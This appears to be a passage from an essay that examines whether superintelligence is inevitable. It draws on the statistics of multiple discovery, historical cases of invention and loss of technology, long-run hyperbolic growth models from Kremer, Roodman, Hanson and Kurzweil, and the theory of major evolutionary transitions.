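Even a large share of multiples, inventions made independently by more than one person, would not show that inventions are inevitable. If the inventions that were ready had an average of one finder each, 37% would never be made, though 42% of those that were made would be multiples. For 95% to be made, the average would have to be three, and then only about 16% of the inventions made would have a single finder.

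Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. If the number of discoverers per discovery follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m*, the ratio of triplets to doublets is *m*/3, so *m* is about 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. On this rough estimate, about 43% of the discoveries that were ready to be made would have had no discoverer. The estimate depends on complete lists of discoverers, but historians may miss second or third discoverers, especially of minor findings.

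### What the counts show

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looks at studies that count ordinary discoveries as well as famous ones. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where a public databank records nearly every solved protein structure, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent team. For American patents the rate was only about 0.02%, even counting every dispute over who invented something first as simultaneous invention.

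The simple model assumes that inventors work independently, but most of them stop once somebody else has published. The counts therefore include only the people who happened to be working on the same problem at the same time, so the figure for proteins shouldn't be taken literally. Taken literally, it would put us in the top row of the table, where 94% of the discoveries that are ready to be made go unmade.

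Clancy allows for this by treating 2–3% as the chance per year that somebody else makes a discovery if the original discoverer gives up. The chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is then between 54% and 67%. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would be 12%. The chance of discovery reaches 95% after about 118 years at 2.5% a year, but after only 28 years at 10%. So whether we call the discovery inevitable depends a great deal on how long we are prepared to wait.

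The model also assumes that every invention is equally easy to find and equally attractive, but researchers concentrate on problems that look important. Hill and Stein found that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley reports that, according to surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. He thinks the exceptions are often due to accidents or experimental errors.

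Clancy concludes that the main developments in science and technology are robust to accidents of history but the minor ones are not, and that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. For example, Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in peas in 1866, but hardly anyone took it up until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results within months of each other.

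This distinction helps the case for superintelligence, because its importance is obvious. If it is possible, many teams will try to build it, and no single person's death or change of mind is likely to prevent it. But the simple model has a third weakness, which is that it considers only inventions known to be possible. Inventors in many countries have independently designed perpetual-motion machines, and none has worked.

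Barnett and colleagues also claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. The maser, which amplifies microwaves and led to the laser, is harder to reconcile with this claim. In an extract in (Roughly) Daily, Brian Potter reports the historian Joan Bromberg's observation that the maser's scientific and technical predecessors existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Yet Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea independently in Moscow in the early 1950s. Perhaps the missing prerequisite was the microwave experience physicists gained from wartime radar. That explanation is reasonable, but if we can always explain a delay by adding another prerequisite, no evidence could disprove the claim that inventions come promptly.

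### When scientists stop talking to each other

The First World War separated scientists who had shared their work. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Clancy describes a study by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, which found that the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. If the next discoveries had been obvious to everyone, the two sides should have kept working on much the same things.

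During the Cold War, Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold led Soviet mathematicians into areas that few Americans studied. In 1990 Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, said that Soviet work had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. But it isn't clear that American mathematics as a whole improved much when Soviet results became available. The two countries may have shared their most important ideas all along, or found them separately.

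### What the Aztecs had

Isolated civilisations are a better test, because they didn't share teachers or textbooks. Barnett and colleagues claim that the Aztecs and the Spaniards both used the concept of zero, and that distant civilisations independently developed metallurgy, the wheel and writing. The archaeological evidence for these examples is mixed.

- *Zero.* The Maya used a zero in calendar dates by the fourth century CE, independently of India. The Spaniards did not invent theirs, but got it from India through the Arabs. Ordinary Aztec numerals repeated signs for 1, 20, 400 and 8,000, so they needed no zero, although scholars have read one in a few land records from around Texcoco.
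- *Metallurgy.* People in the Andes worked gold by about 2000 BCE, with no known help from the Old World. Smiths in western Mexico learned the craft from South America after about 600 CE, and they made many bells and ornaments as well as tools. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived.
- *The wheel.* Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures with working wheels, but archaeologists have found no carts. The region had no horses or oxen to pull them.
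- *Writing.* This is a strong case, because people in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica almost certainly invented writing separately.

Farming, which the list leaves out, is an even better example. People started farming independently in at least half a dozen regions, including New Guinea, within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age.

The Incas are the most awkward case because they built the largest empire in the Americas before Columbus without the wheel, iron or a written language, as Ferrara points out in *How The Inca Used Knots To Tell Stories*. They kept records on *khipus*, sets of knotted cords in which a knot's type and position could represent a number. The anthropology magazine Sapiens also describes narrative khipus, though nobody can yet read them like a text.

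Khipus are evidence against the claim that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But they fit Bostrom's conjecture rather well, because an empire that needed to count people and goods found a way to do it. Evidence for convergence generally looks stronger when we describe technologies by what they do instead of how they work. Anyone who relies on this evidence should say which kind of description they are using before looking at the cases.

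There are also fewer independent cases than it seems, because ideas spread widely within Eurasia and within the Americas. Comparing the Aztecs with the Spaniards is therefore close to comparing one hemisphere with the other.

### Tasmania's lost tools

Isolation can also make people lose technologies. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found older bone tools there, but almost none from the last 3,000 years or so. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the population, which he put at about 4,000 when Europeans arrived, had been too small to keep all its skills.

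In his model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the best craftsman. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population produces more of these lucky improvements. If *N* is the number of learners, then

change in average skill = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short, and *β* measures how much the copies vary. Average skill stays constant in a group of *N* = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577) people. That is about 83 people for a simple skill with *α*/*β* = 5, and about 1,700 for a harder one with *α*/*β* = 8. A group smaller than this gradually gets worse at the skill.

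Henrich's critics doubt both the model and its application. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on their environment and way of life than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the model's result depends on learners being able to identify and copy the best craftsman, and that studies of other hunter-gatherers often find no link between population and the number of tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found such a link in 2010, for fishing tools on ten Pacific islands. Tasmanians may also have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them, not because they forgot how to make them.

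If Henrich is right, inventions accumulate only if enough people are in contact with one another. This is much less of a worry in a world of eight billion people with digital records, unless a catastrophe splits it into isolated groups.

### Movable type in China and Europe

Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay in China in the 1040s, about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Mainz. Koreans were also printing with metal type before Gutenberg was born. There is no good evidence that Gutenberg knew of either, so movable type may be another invention that people came up with independently more than once.

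Movable type had very different effects in Europe and China, though. European printers needed at most a few hundred kinds of character, and within fifty years they had produced millions of books. Chinese printers needed thousands, so carving a whole page into a wooden block was usually cheaper, and they could keep the block to print more copies when somebody wanted them. Most therefore continued to use blocks until the nineteenth century.

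Movable type mattered most somewhere other than where it first appeared, so we couldn't learn what happened to the societies even from a complete tech tree with every date on it. A determinist can still reasonably say that both societies obtained cheap books, and that China had them first.

### Which societies count?

Determinists sometimes dismiss cases like these because the societies were premodern or never came close to industrialising. Matthijs Maas objects in *No True Scotland* that determinists have no principled way to decide which societies to exclude. If a civilisation is defined as a society with stone monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations converged on these things.

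Cahokia, a large settlement near modern St Louis, was the centre of a complex, hierarchical society that had no writing. The cities of the Indus Valley had trade, monuments and a script, but seem to have been more egalitarian than other early states. In Neolithic Britain, subsistence farmers built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids at Giza. One archaeologist estimated that building it took at least as large a share of their output as the space programme took of United States output in the 1970s.

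Maas says historians don't agree on which technologies led towards the Industrial Revolution, which is a problem for a determinist who wants to count only those. Mining matters most if coal was the key, and printing if it was the exchange of ideas. He adds that slow change can make premodern societies easier to study, because the effects of one invention have time to appear before the next arrives.

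Maas is right that such cases belong in the evidence. They show that societies can organise themselves and solve practical problems in more ways than the essay suggests. But few show a society that stayed in contact with rivals and permanently went without something that gave those rivals a large advantage. So they are stronger evidence against a fixed order, and against the claim that certain institutions must appear at certain stages, than against the completion conjecture.

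### Can one decision change the destination?

Critics also object that a few rare events have enormous effects, so history doesn't average out as Barnett and colleagues suppose. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm to his superiors. Had he reported an attack, they might have ordered a nuclear strike. The critics conclude that small differences accumulate, so technological histories move further apart over time.

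Whether an invention is bound to come depends on whether rare events can only delay it or can also prevent it. Suppose a technology requires 100 successive steps, each taking ten years on average. If the times are independent and exponentially distributed, the sequence takes 1,000 years on average, with a standard deviation of 10 × √100 = 100 years. Each step adds to the uncertainty about the date, but people still get the technology. Now suppose each step also has a 1% chance of ending the effort for good. The chance of completing all 100 is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

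Most decisive events in history, even terrible ones, have been delays or detours like those in the first calculation. A nuclear war in 1983 could have been one too, if the survivors had eventually rebuilt their laboratories. It would have changed the destination only if they had never resumed research, and then the condition in Bostrom's conjecture would have failed. The objection is therefore strong against any claim about dates and against the claim that technological development cannot end, but weaker against the claim that research will reach the destination if it continues.

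The same goes for the argument that modern science itself was an accident, perhaps because the medieval Church weakened kinship networks and made room for universities. This could well be true, and Mokyr (2001) likewise argues that the history of technology is more contingent than people usually think. But modern science already exists, so whether it arose by accident matters for whether another planet would develop computers, and much less for what people with computers will do next.

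Clancy concludes in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that choices can greatly affect the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that major technologies would probably appear eventually in some form. That seems about right, though "eventually" could mean centuries.

### One planet

We can't tell from the history of invention whether superintelligence is possible. If it is, somebody needs to build it only once, because others can then copy it or buy access to it. Suppose ten companies each have a 30% chance of success within some period. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If they all depend on the same unproven idea, the probability could be as low as 30%.

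AI companies fall between these extremes. They employ different people and can go bankrupt separately, but they read the same research and buy similar chips. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. Google and Anthropic had comparable models by early 2024. This is good evidence that no single company was indispensable, but much weaker evidence that their shared approach leads to superintelligence, since all three used the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

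A connected world also has fewer backups. When the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed, people in China and Mexico knew nothing about it and continued as before. A global war or a worldwide ban on AI research would affect every country that could build superintelligence, so no separate civilisation could carry on the work.

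## Does the long-run growth curve point to superintelligence?

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that doubling took about 900 years in the age of farming and more than 200,000 years before that. Several writers have fitted curves to this acceleration and extended them into the twenty-first century, where some rise to infinity, though nobody expects output to do so. According to the *argument from acceleration*, the pattern makes another enormous speed-up likely, and machines more intelligent than people are its most plausible cause.

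This argument holds only if the cause of past acceleration is still at work, so it matters what that cause was. The argument doesn't depend on inventions coming in any particular order.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) combined two older ideas. Thomas Malthus thought that population grows until most people are back at subsistence, so better technology eventually produces more people rather than richer ones. Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon thought that more people means more inventors. A larger population also gets more total benefit from each invention, because inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people will use it or a hundred million.

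In the model, *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. Output is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *α* is less than 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the one before. If income per person always returns to subsistence, the population the land supports is proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − *α*)). Kremer took one third as a generous estimate of 1 − *α*, the share of output that goes to land. With that estimate, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

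He also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of population = [*g*/(1 − *α*)] × *p*

This is *hyperbolic growth*, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the population grows. In exponential growth, that rate stays constant.

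Suppose the growth rate is 1% times the current size, and size starts at 1. After *t* years, the size is 100/(100 − *t*).

| Year | Hyperbolic growth | Steady 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 2.7 |
| 100 | No value | 2.7 |

The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25, the third 12.5, and so on. These times add up to 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. At year 100 the formula divides by zero and no longer describes anything.

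Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, by 0.07% from then until 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. Annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and this relation accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates across 37 periods.

Kremer also compared regions that had been out of contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land should have had more advanced technology by 1500, and they did. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Mainland Australia came next, with the boomerang and the spear-thrower, which Tasmanians lacked. The last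 people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Chance alone would put the four regions still inhabited in this order one time in 24.

But these are only four cases, and the regions differed in more than size, for instance in which animals people could domesticate. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate he used.

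### Friday, 13 November 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had already fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Their formula was

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

and the typical error was about 7%. The formula reaches infinity late in 2026, and they named Friday, 13 November as doomsday. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really believe this would happen. He wanted people to think about birth control.

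The formula predicted population well for a generation. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still higher than the formula predicted in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. Another refit, *End of the world in 2026?*, finds that population stopped following the curve around 2000. For 2016, the formula predicted nearly 17 billion people, but there were about 7.5 billion. In October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, there are about 8.3 billion, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

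Kremer's explanation is that people cannot have children fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological progress. Incomes therefore rise above subsistence, and at high incomes families choose to have fewer children. In a fuller version of his model that includes this effect, growth doesn't go to infinity and can settle at a steady rate.

Population also stopped growing during the Mongol invasions and the Thirty Years' War, and recovered afterwards. But the recent slowdown came from prosperity, so there is no disaster to recover from. A larger population may still produce more ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to further population growth. Anyone who wants to extend the curve now has to find another way for new ideas to increase the production of ideas.

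### From population to output

One response is to measure output, since rich countries can pay for more research even if their populations stop growing. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) does this from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at about $74 trillion.

Roodman let the growth rate be proportional to output raised to a power *B*. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, and if *B* is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55, but any value above 0 makes output infinite at a finite date. He also added random shocks that carry forward, because a plague affects the size of the economy for generations. Projecting from 2019, his model gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

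We can check how much this date depends on the long-run trend. Ignoring the shocks, the time left before infinity is

1 / (*B* × current growth rate)

A doubling between 2000 and 2019 means growth of about 3.65% a year. At that rate, the formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.0365), or about 50 years, which puts infinity in 2069. For infinity to come in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. So the forecast assumes that growth will first return to a trend it had fallen well below.

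Roodman himself found that output since 1990 has grown more slowly than his model would predict from earlier history. He also found that output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths he simulated from earlier data. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, so the industrial revolution looks more like a break with the past than a continuation of one smooth curve.

His simulations starting in 10,000 BCE also give reason to be cautious about predicting dates. In one of the twenty he plotted, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. An explosion was almost certain eventually in this model, but its timing depended heavily on chance.

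### A few jumps instead of one curve

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the last. The version he revised in 2000 has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

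The three modes fitted world output with an average error of 1.7%, while the best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But three modes have more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, so they should fit better.

Hanson then estimated that if the next change resembled the earlier ones, the economy would double every one to three weeks. He thought this change was likely to come within a century. In another essay of the same year, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he used a model of investment to estimate that the switch to fast growth was roughly a century and a half away.

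The industrial mode did not become dominant by the date Hanson's model predicted. In his equations, the growth rate at that point is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth around 2020 was well below that, even before the pandemic. Hanson said, however, that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates. With data only up to 1900, the same model put the transition at about 2060.

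A larger problem is that he had only two economic transitions to learn from, plus an earlier period in which animal brains grew. We can't tell much from so few cases about how large the next transition would be, or whether there will be one.

### Milestones and scores

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most direct link between accelerating progress and machine intelligence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. He argues that progress accelerates because people use the tools of one stage to build the next. He notes that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, whereas computers now work out many of the details of new ones.

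He says the rate of progress doubles every decade. If we count each decade at its final rate, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. Both figures follow from the assumed doubling, so they are not evidence for it. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* objects that if progress means advances in knowledge, understanding or well-being, the claim must be wildly wrong.

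By "singularity," Kurzweil means technological change so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. This differs from the singularity of a hyperbola, which is the point where the curve goes to infinity. Kurzweil's rate of progress doubles every decade, so it grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

One of his charts uses lists of milestones from the early universe to the computer and plots the time between each milestone and the next, which shrinks steadily. Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, reanalysed one such list in 2018 and found an almost perfect hyperbola with a singularity in about 2029. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. But Korotayev drew the opposite conclusion from the curve. He interpreted the date as a turning point after which change would slow down, because world population growth had slowed in the same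 way.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled milestones that Kurzweil used, became one of Kurzweil's critics. In 2002 Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-shaped curve to thirteen sets of milestones and preferred the S-curve. If the S-curve is right, the rate of change has already reached its maximum. He also complained that the results depend heavily on which events people include.

Suppose a historian, to whom recent events seem more important, picks one great event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so history seems to speed up tenfold each time and to approach a singularity at about the present. A monk who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have found a singularity around then. Korotayev's two lists don't remove this problem, because the compilers of both were looking back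 from the same period.

Modis's S-curves raise a second difficulty, because an S-curve begins almost exactly like an exponential. If both start at 1 with the same growth rate and the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, the S-curve is at 9.9 when the exponential reaches 10, and no historical data are good enough to tell them apart. When the exponential reaches 1,000, the S-curve is at 500. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limit, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. That has happened repeatedly in computing, but each time somebody had to find the replacement.

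The historian Ian Morris avoided milestones by scoring societies on energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity for war and information technology. Each measure is worth up to 250 points in the year 2000. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), the West scores about 43 points at the height of the Roman Empire, doesn't pass that level until the eighteenth century, and reaches 906 in 2000, when the East scores 564. If both keep rising at their twentieth-century rates, their scores would meet in 2103 at more than 5,000 points.

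If each trait supplied a quarter of those points, the largest city would have more than 130 million people, five times as many as Tokyo had in 2000. Morris did not think society could continue as before on that scale. He considered both Kurzweil's singularity and a collapse he called Nightfall. His index doesn't show which is more likely. Its fourth trait covers how people store and communicate information, not how well machines think.

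### What do we know about the year 1?

All the curves that reach back before 1500 depend on guesses about population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000–400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. *20 Century*, an essay on long-run world output, warns that agreement among different authorities' estimates doesn't make them correct, and mentions one estimate for 5000 BC that is about eight times the others.

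An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could account for the apparent acceleration in growth before 1500. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rises from about 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If there were really 255 million people in the year 1, one and a half times as many, growth would fall from 0.042% to 0.034%.

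Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly increased around the industrial revolution, but found very little evidence of a hyperbolic trend before it. A single jump fits the data at least as well. He also thought Kremer's model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed in a reply that the figures for the year 1 are too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it fits the more reliable data after 1500 and needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate modes. Roodman, replying under the same review, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth is exactly proportional to size, while a singularity requires only that *B* be greater than zero.

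Both replies are fair, but they make the case depend mainly on the last five centuries, which contain one industrial revolution. Roodman came to find it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, and they don't seem to support a much stronger claim.

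### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Growth since the 1960s doesn't help the argument either. A comment quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* suggests that peak growth may already be in the past, since the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 but by only 3.5% per year after it had doubled three more times. DeLong (2017), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, likewise points to how completely work and home life have changed since 1750.

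*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, offered one reason for a slowdown. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the United States economy, research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not increased.

This doesn't automatically rule out hyperbolic growth. If output pays for enough additional researchers, their numbers can outrun the difficulty. Kremer worked out the condition using an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Write *s* for land's share of output. Let *β* measure how fast research gets harder, so that a 1% higher level of technology requires about *β*% more research effort for the same percentage gain. The growth rate of population is then proportional to

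*p*^(1 − *sβ*)

and growth accelerates only if *sβ* is less than 1. Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* at about 3.1 for the American economy. With land's share at one third, the exponent is 1 − 1.03, or slightly below zero, and the acceleration vanishes. With land's share at one tenth, it is 0.69 and the acceleration returns. Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one estimates it from recent data. Using twentieth-century American research to describe ancient farmers is questionable, but the calculation shows how easily the conclusion changes.

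Tom Davidson, a researcher who worked with Roodman, thinks one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steadiness of recent growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for about 150 years. In the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth needs more and more researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that growth can accelerate again if more output leads to more people, as it once did. AI systems that do research could take the place of those people.

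More recent work suggests a slower acceleration. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only about 4% higher by 2040, and about 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. The gains are limited by what they call weak links, the tasks that machines can't yet do. If machines did nine out of ten equally long stages of a project instantly, the project would go at most ten times faster, because people would still have to do the tenth. But Jones and Tonetti set their model to match past automation, so it would understate the change if AI took over tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

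### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper objected to this kind of reasoning before anyone drew these curves. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he distinguished a law, which holds whenever its conditions are met, from a trend, which is a fact about what happened in some place and period. A trend can last for thousands of years and then change within a decade. His example was population growth, whose rate peaked and began to fall about a decade after the book was published.

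His argument still allows us to explain a trend by the conditions that sustain it, and then ask whether those conditions will last. Kremer's model is useful because it explains the acceleration by a feedback loop between population and ideas, so we can see which half of the loop broke in the twentieth century. A hyperbola fitted to milestones doesn't give us any such conditions to check.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it. He held that we can't predict by scientific methods what we will know in future, since working out a future discovery now would mean we had already made it.

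This counts against anyone who claims to know how a superintelligence will work or when somebody will build one. It has less force against conditional forecasts, which Popper allowed. People can also sensibly expect an achievement before they know how to bring it about. In the 1890s many engineers expected powered flight, and they had birds as an example. Engineers who expect intelligent machines have the example of brains, but no known brain greatly exceeds human intelligence.

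### Which technology would continue the curve?

Even if all these objections fail and growth does take off again, the curve would not identify the technology responsible, because it measures only output or population. An economist who had fitted a hyperbola in 1700 could not have deduced the steam engine or the electric motor from it.

Roodman calls AI the most plausible channel for another explosion. He notes that machines perform basic operations a million times faster than brains, and that researchers are getting better at making machines work like brains. Hanson mentioned computers that replace most human labour, but also mature nanotechnology. These suggestions are reasonable, but their support comes from engineering and doesn't depend on the long-run growth data.

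Even if AI speeds up growth, that growth does not require superintelligence, and neither does full automation. In Kremer's simple model, every inventor has the same chance of discovering something. If a factory could build machines as capable as an ordinary researcher, more output would again lead to more inventors, whose discoveries would raise output further.

The same equations allow for collapse. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, the explosive growth in his simulation turned into a collapse. He did not offer this as a forecast, but it means that a tendency to accelerate does not establish that growth will continue.

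To infer superintelligence from the growth curve, someone would therefore have to show four further things:

1. Machines can do the work of inventors cheaply enough for more output to buy more research.
2. They can do nearly all of it, so that the remaining human tasks don't hold the rest back.
3. The additional research leads to superintelligence, perhaps because AI systems improve AI research itself.
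4. Nothing stops the process first.

The third is the premise called Destination, and no amount of data on population or output can establish it.

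## Is machine intelligence the next major step in evolution?

Some biologists consider the future of machine intelligence in light of the history of life, a much longer record than that of economic growth. They ask whether machine intelligence could be part of the next *major evolutionary transition*, a change in which separate units combine into a new one, or living things begin to store and pass on information in a new way.

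John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out the theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Their eight examples run from the first self-copying molecules in compartments to human societies with language. They saw no theoretical reason to expect living things in general to become more complex, but thought such transitions could explain why some lineages had.

### Two tests for a transition

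The definition has two tests. A change passes the *information test* if it creates a new way to store and transmit information. It passes the *individuality test* if things that once reproduced on their own can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

Many-celled bodies pass both tests. A single-celled alga divides and leaves two algae. A human liver cell can divide too, but its descendants die with the body, because only eggs and sperm start new bodies. Liver cells and skin cells carry the same DNA, but each kind also passes its daughter cells a pattern of which genes to use, which is a further system of inheritance. According to Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, cells first benefited from sticking together because size was an advantage. They then evolved controls on cell division, which fail in cancer, and finally set some cells aside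 early in life for reproduction.

But natural selection can't improve the way clumps of cells reproduce until clumps reproduce at all. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the environment can make them start. He imagines a pond where bacteria find enough oxygen only at the surface, and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually gets too heavy and dies. A cell from another mat then settles on the bare reed and grows into a new mat, which resembles the old one because it came from that single cell. The mats now vary, die and leave offspring, although the bacteria haven't evolved any trait for that purpose. Rainey calls this *ecological scaffolding*.

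He also reports an experiment in which two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, shared 60 small wells. Every two days the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, an even mixture, and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds they still had yellow communities. When they chose the 30 at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, but only because the experimenters kept imposing it.

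Language easily passes the information test. A monkey with ten alarm calls can send ten messages, whereas a thousand words can form 10³⁰ ten-word strings. Even if only one in a trillion makes sense, that leaves a billion billion messages. But language fails the individuality test. A couple can have a child without their village reproducing, and villages don't produce offspring villages the way beehives produce new hives.

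Szathmáry keeps language on his revised list, partly because it lets large groups of unrelated people divide work, but other biologists leave it out. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain that the theory has come to focus on new kinds of individual because the original list lacked a common principle. Anyone who calls AI the next transition therefore has to say which criterion it meets.

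### Has digital information caught up with life?

In *Information in the Biosphere*, Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp (2016) rely mainly on the information test. They argue that digital information replicates, varies, competes and acts on the world, as genes do, and that a transition merging biology, technology and society has already begun. They write in the abstract that digital information has reached "a similar magnitude" to the information in the biosphere.

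Their calculations don't support that phrase. They extrapolated an earlier estimate of the world's digital storage to get about 5 × 10²¹ bytes for 2014. A byte can record four letters of DNA, so the genomes of 7.2 billion people, at 6.2 billion letters each, come to

7.2 × 10⁹ × 6.2 × 10⁹ / 4 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ bytes

Digital storage was roughly 500 times larger than that. But the DNA in all the cells on Earth totals about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes, more than two million billion times the digital total. Gillings and colleagues expected digital storage to catch up in about 110 years if it kept growing by 30–38% a year. That estimate assumes 38% growth, and at 30% it would take about 135 years. Both estimates assume that a three-decade trend will continue for more than a century.

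The gap in information transmission is also large. *Planetary Scale Information Transmission in the Biosphere and Technosphere* (2023) estimates that living things transmit about 10²⁴ bits per second, perhaps a billion times as much as our technology does.

The amount of stored information is a poor guide to intelligence. The marbled lungfish, for example, has about forty times as much DNA as a human. The totals for DNA and digital data also count copies, so a billion downloads of one song add as much as a billion different songs.

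Comparing the mechanisms of biological and digital evolution is more useful. Cells make roughly one error for every 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ letters of DNA they copy, and engineers can make digital copying even more accurate. With so few errors, digital variation has to come from somewhere else. Gillings and colleagues point to people and programs that edit and recombine files on purpose. Selection happens when some files spread and others go unread. They call this process more Lamarckian than Darwinian, because a file's copies inherit the changes people have made to it. This is decent evidence that digital information evolves. But the same mechanisms apply to a recipe website as much as to an AI system, so they aren't evidence that digital information evolves towards intelligence.

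### Inheriting your parents' AI

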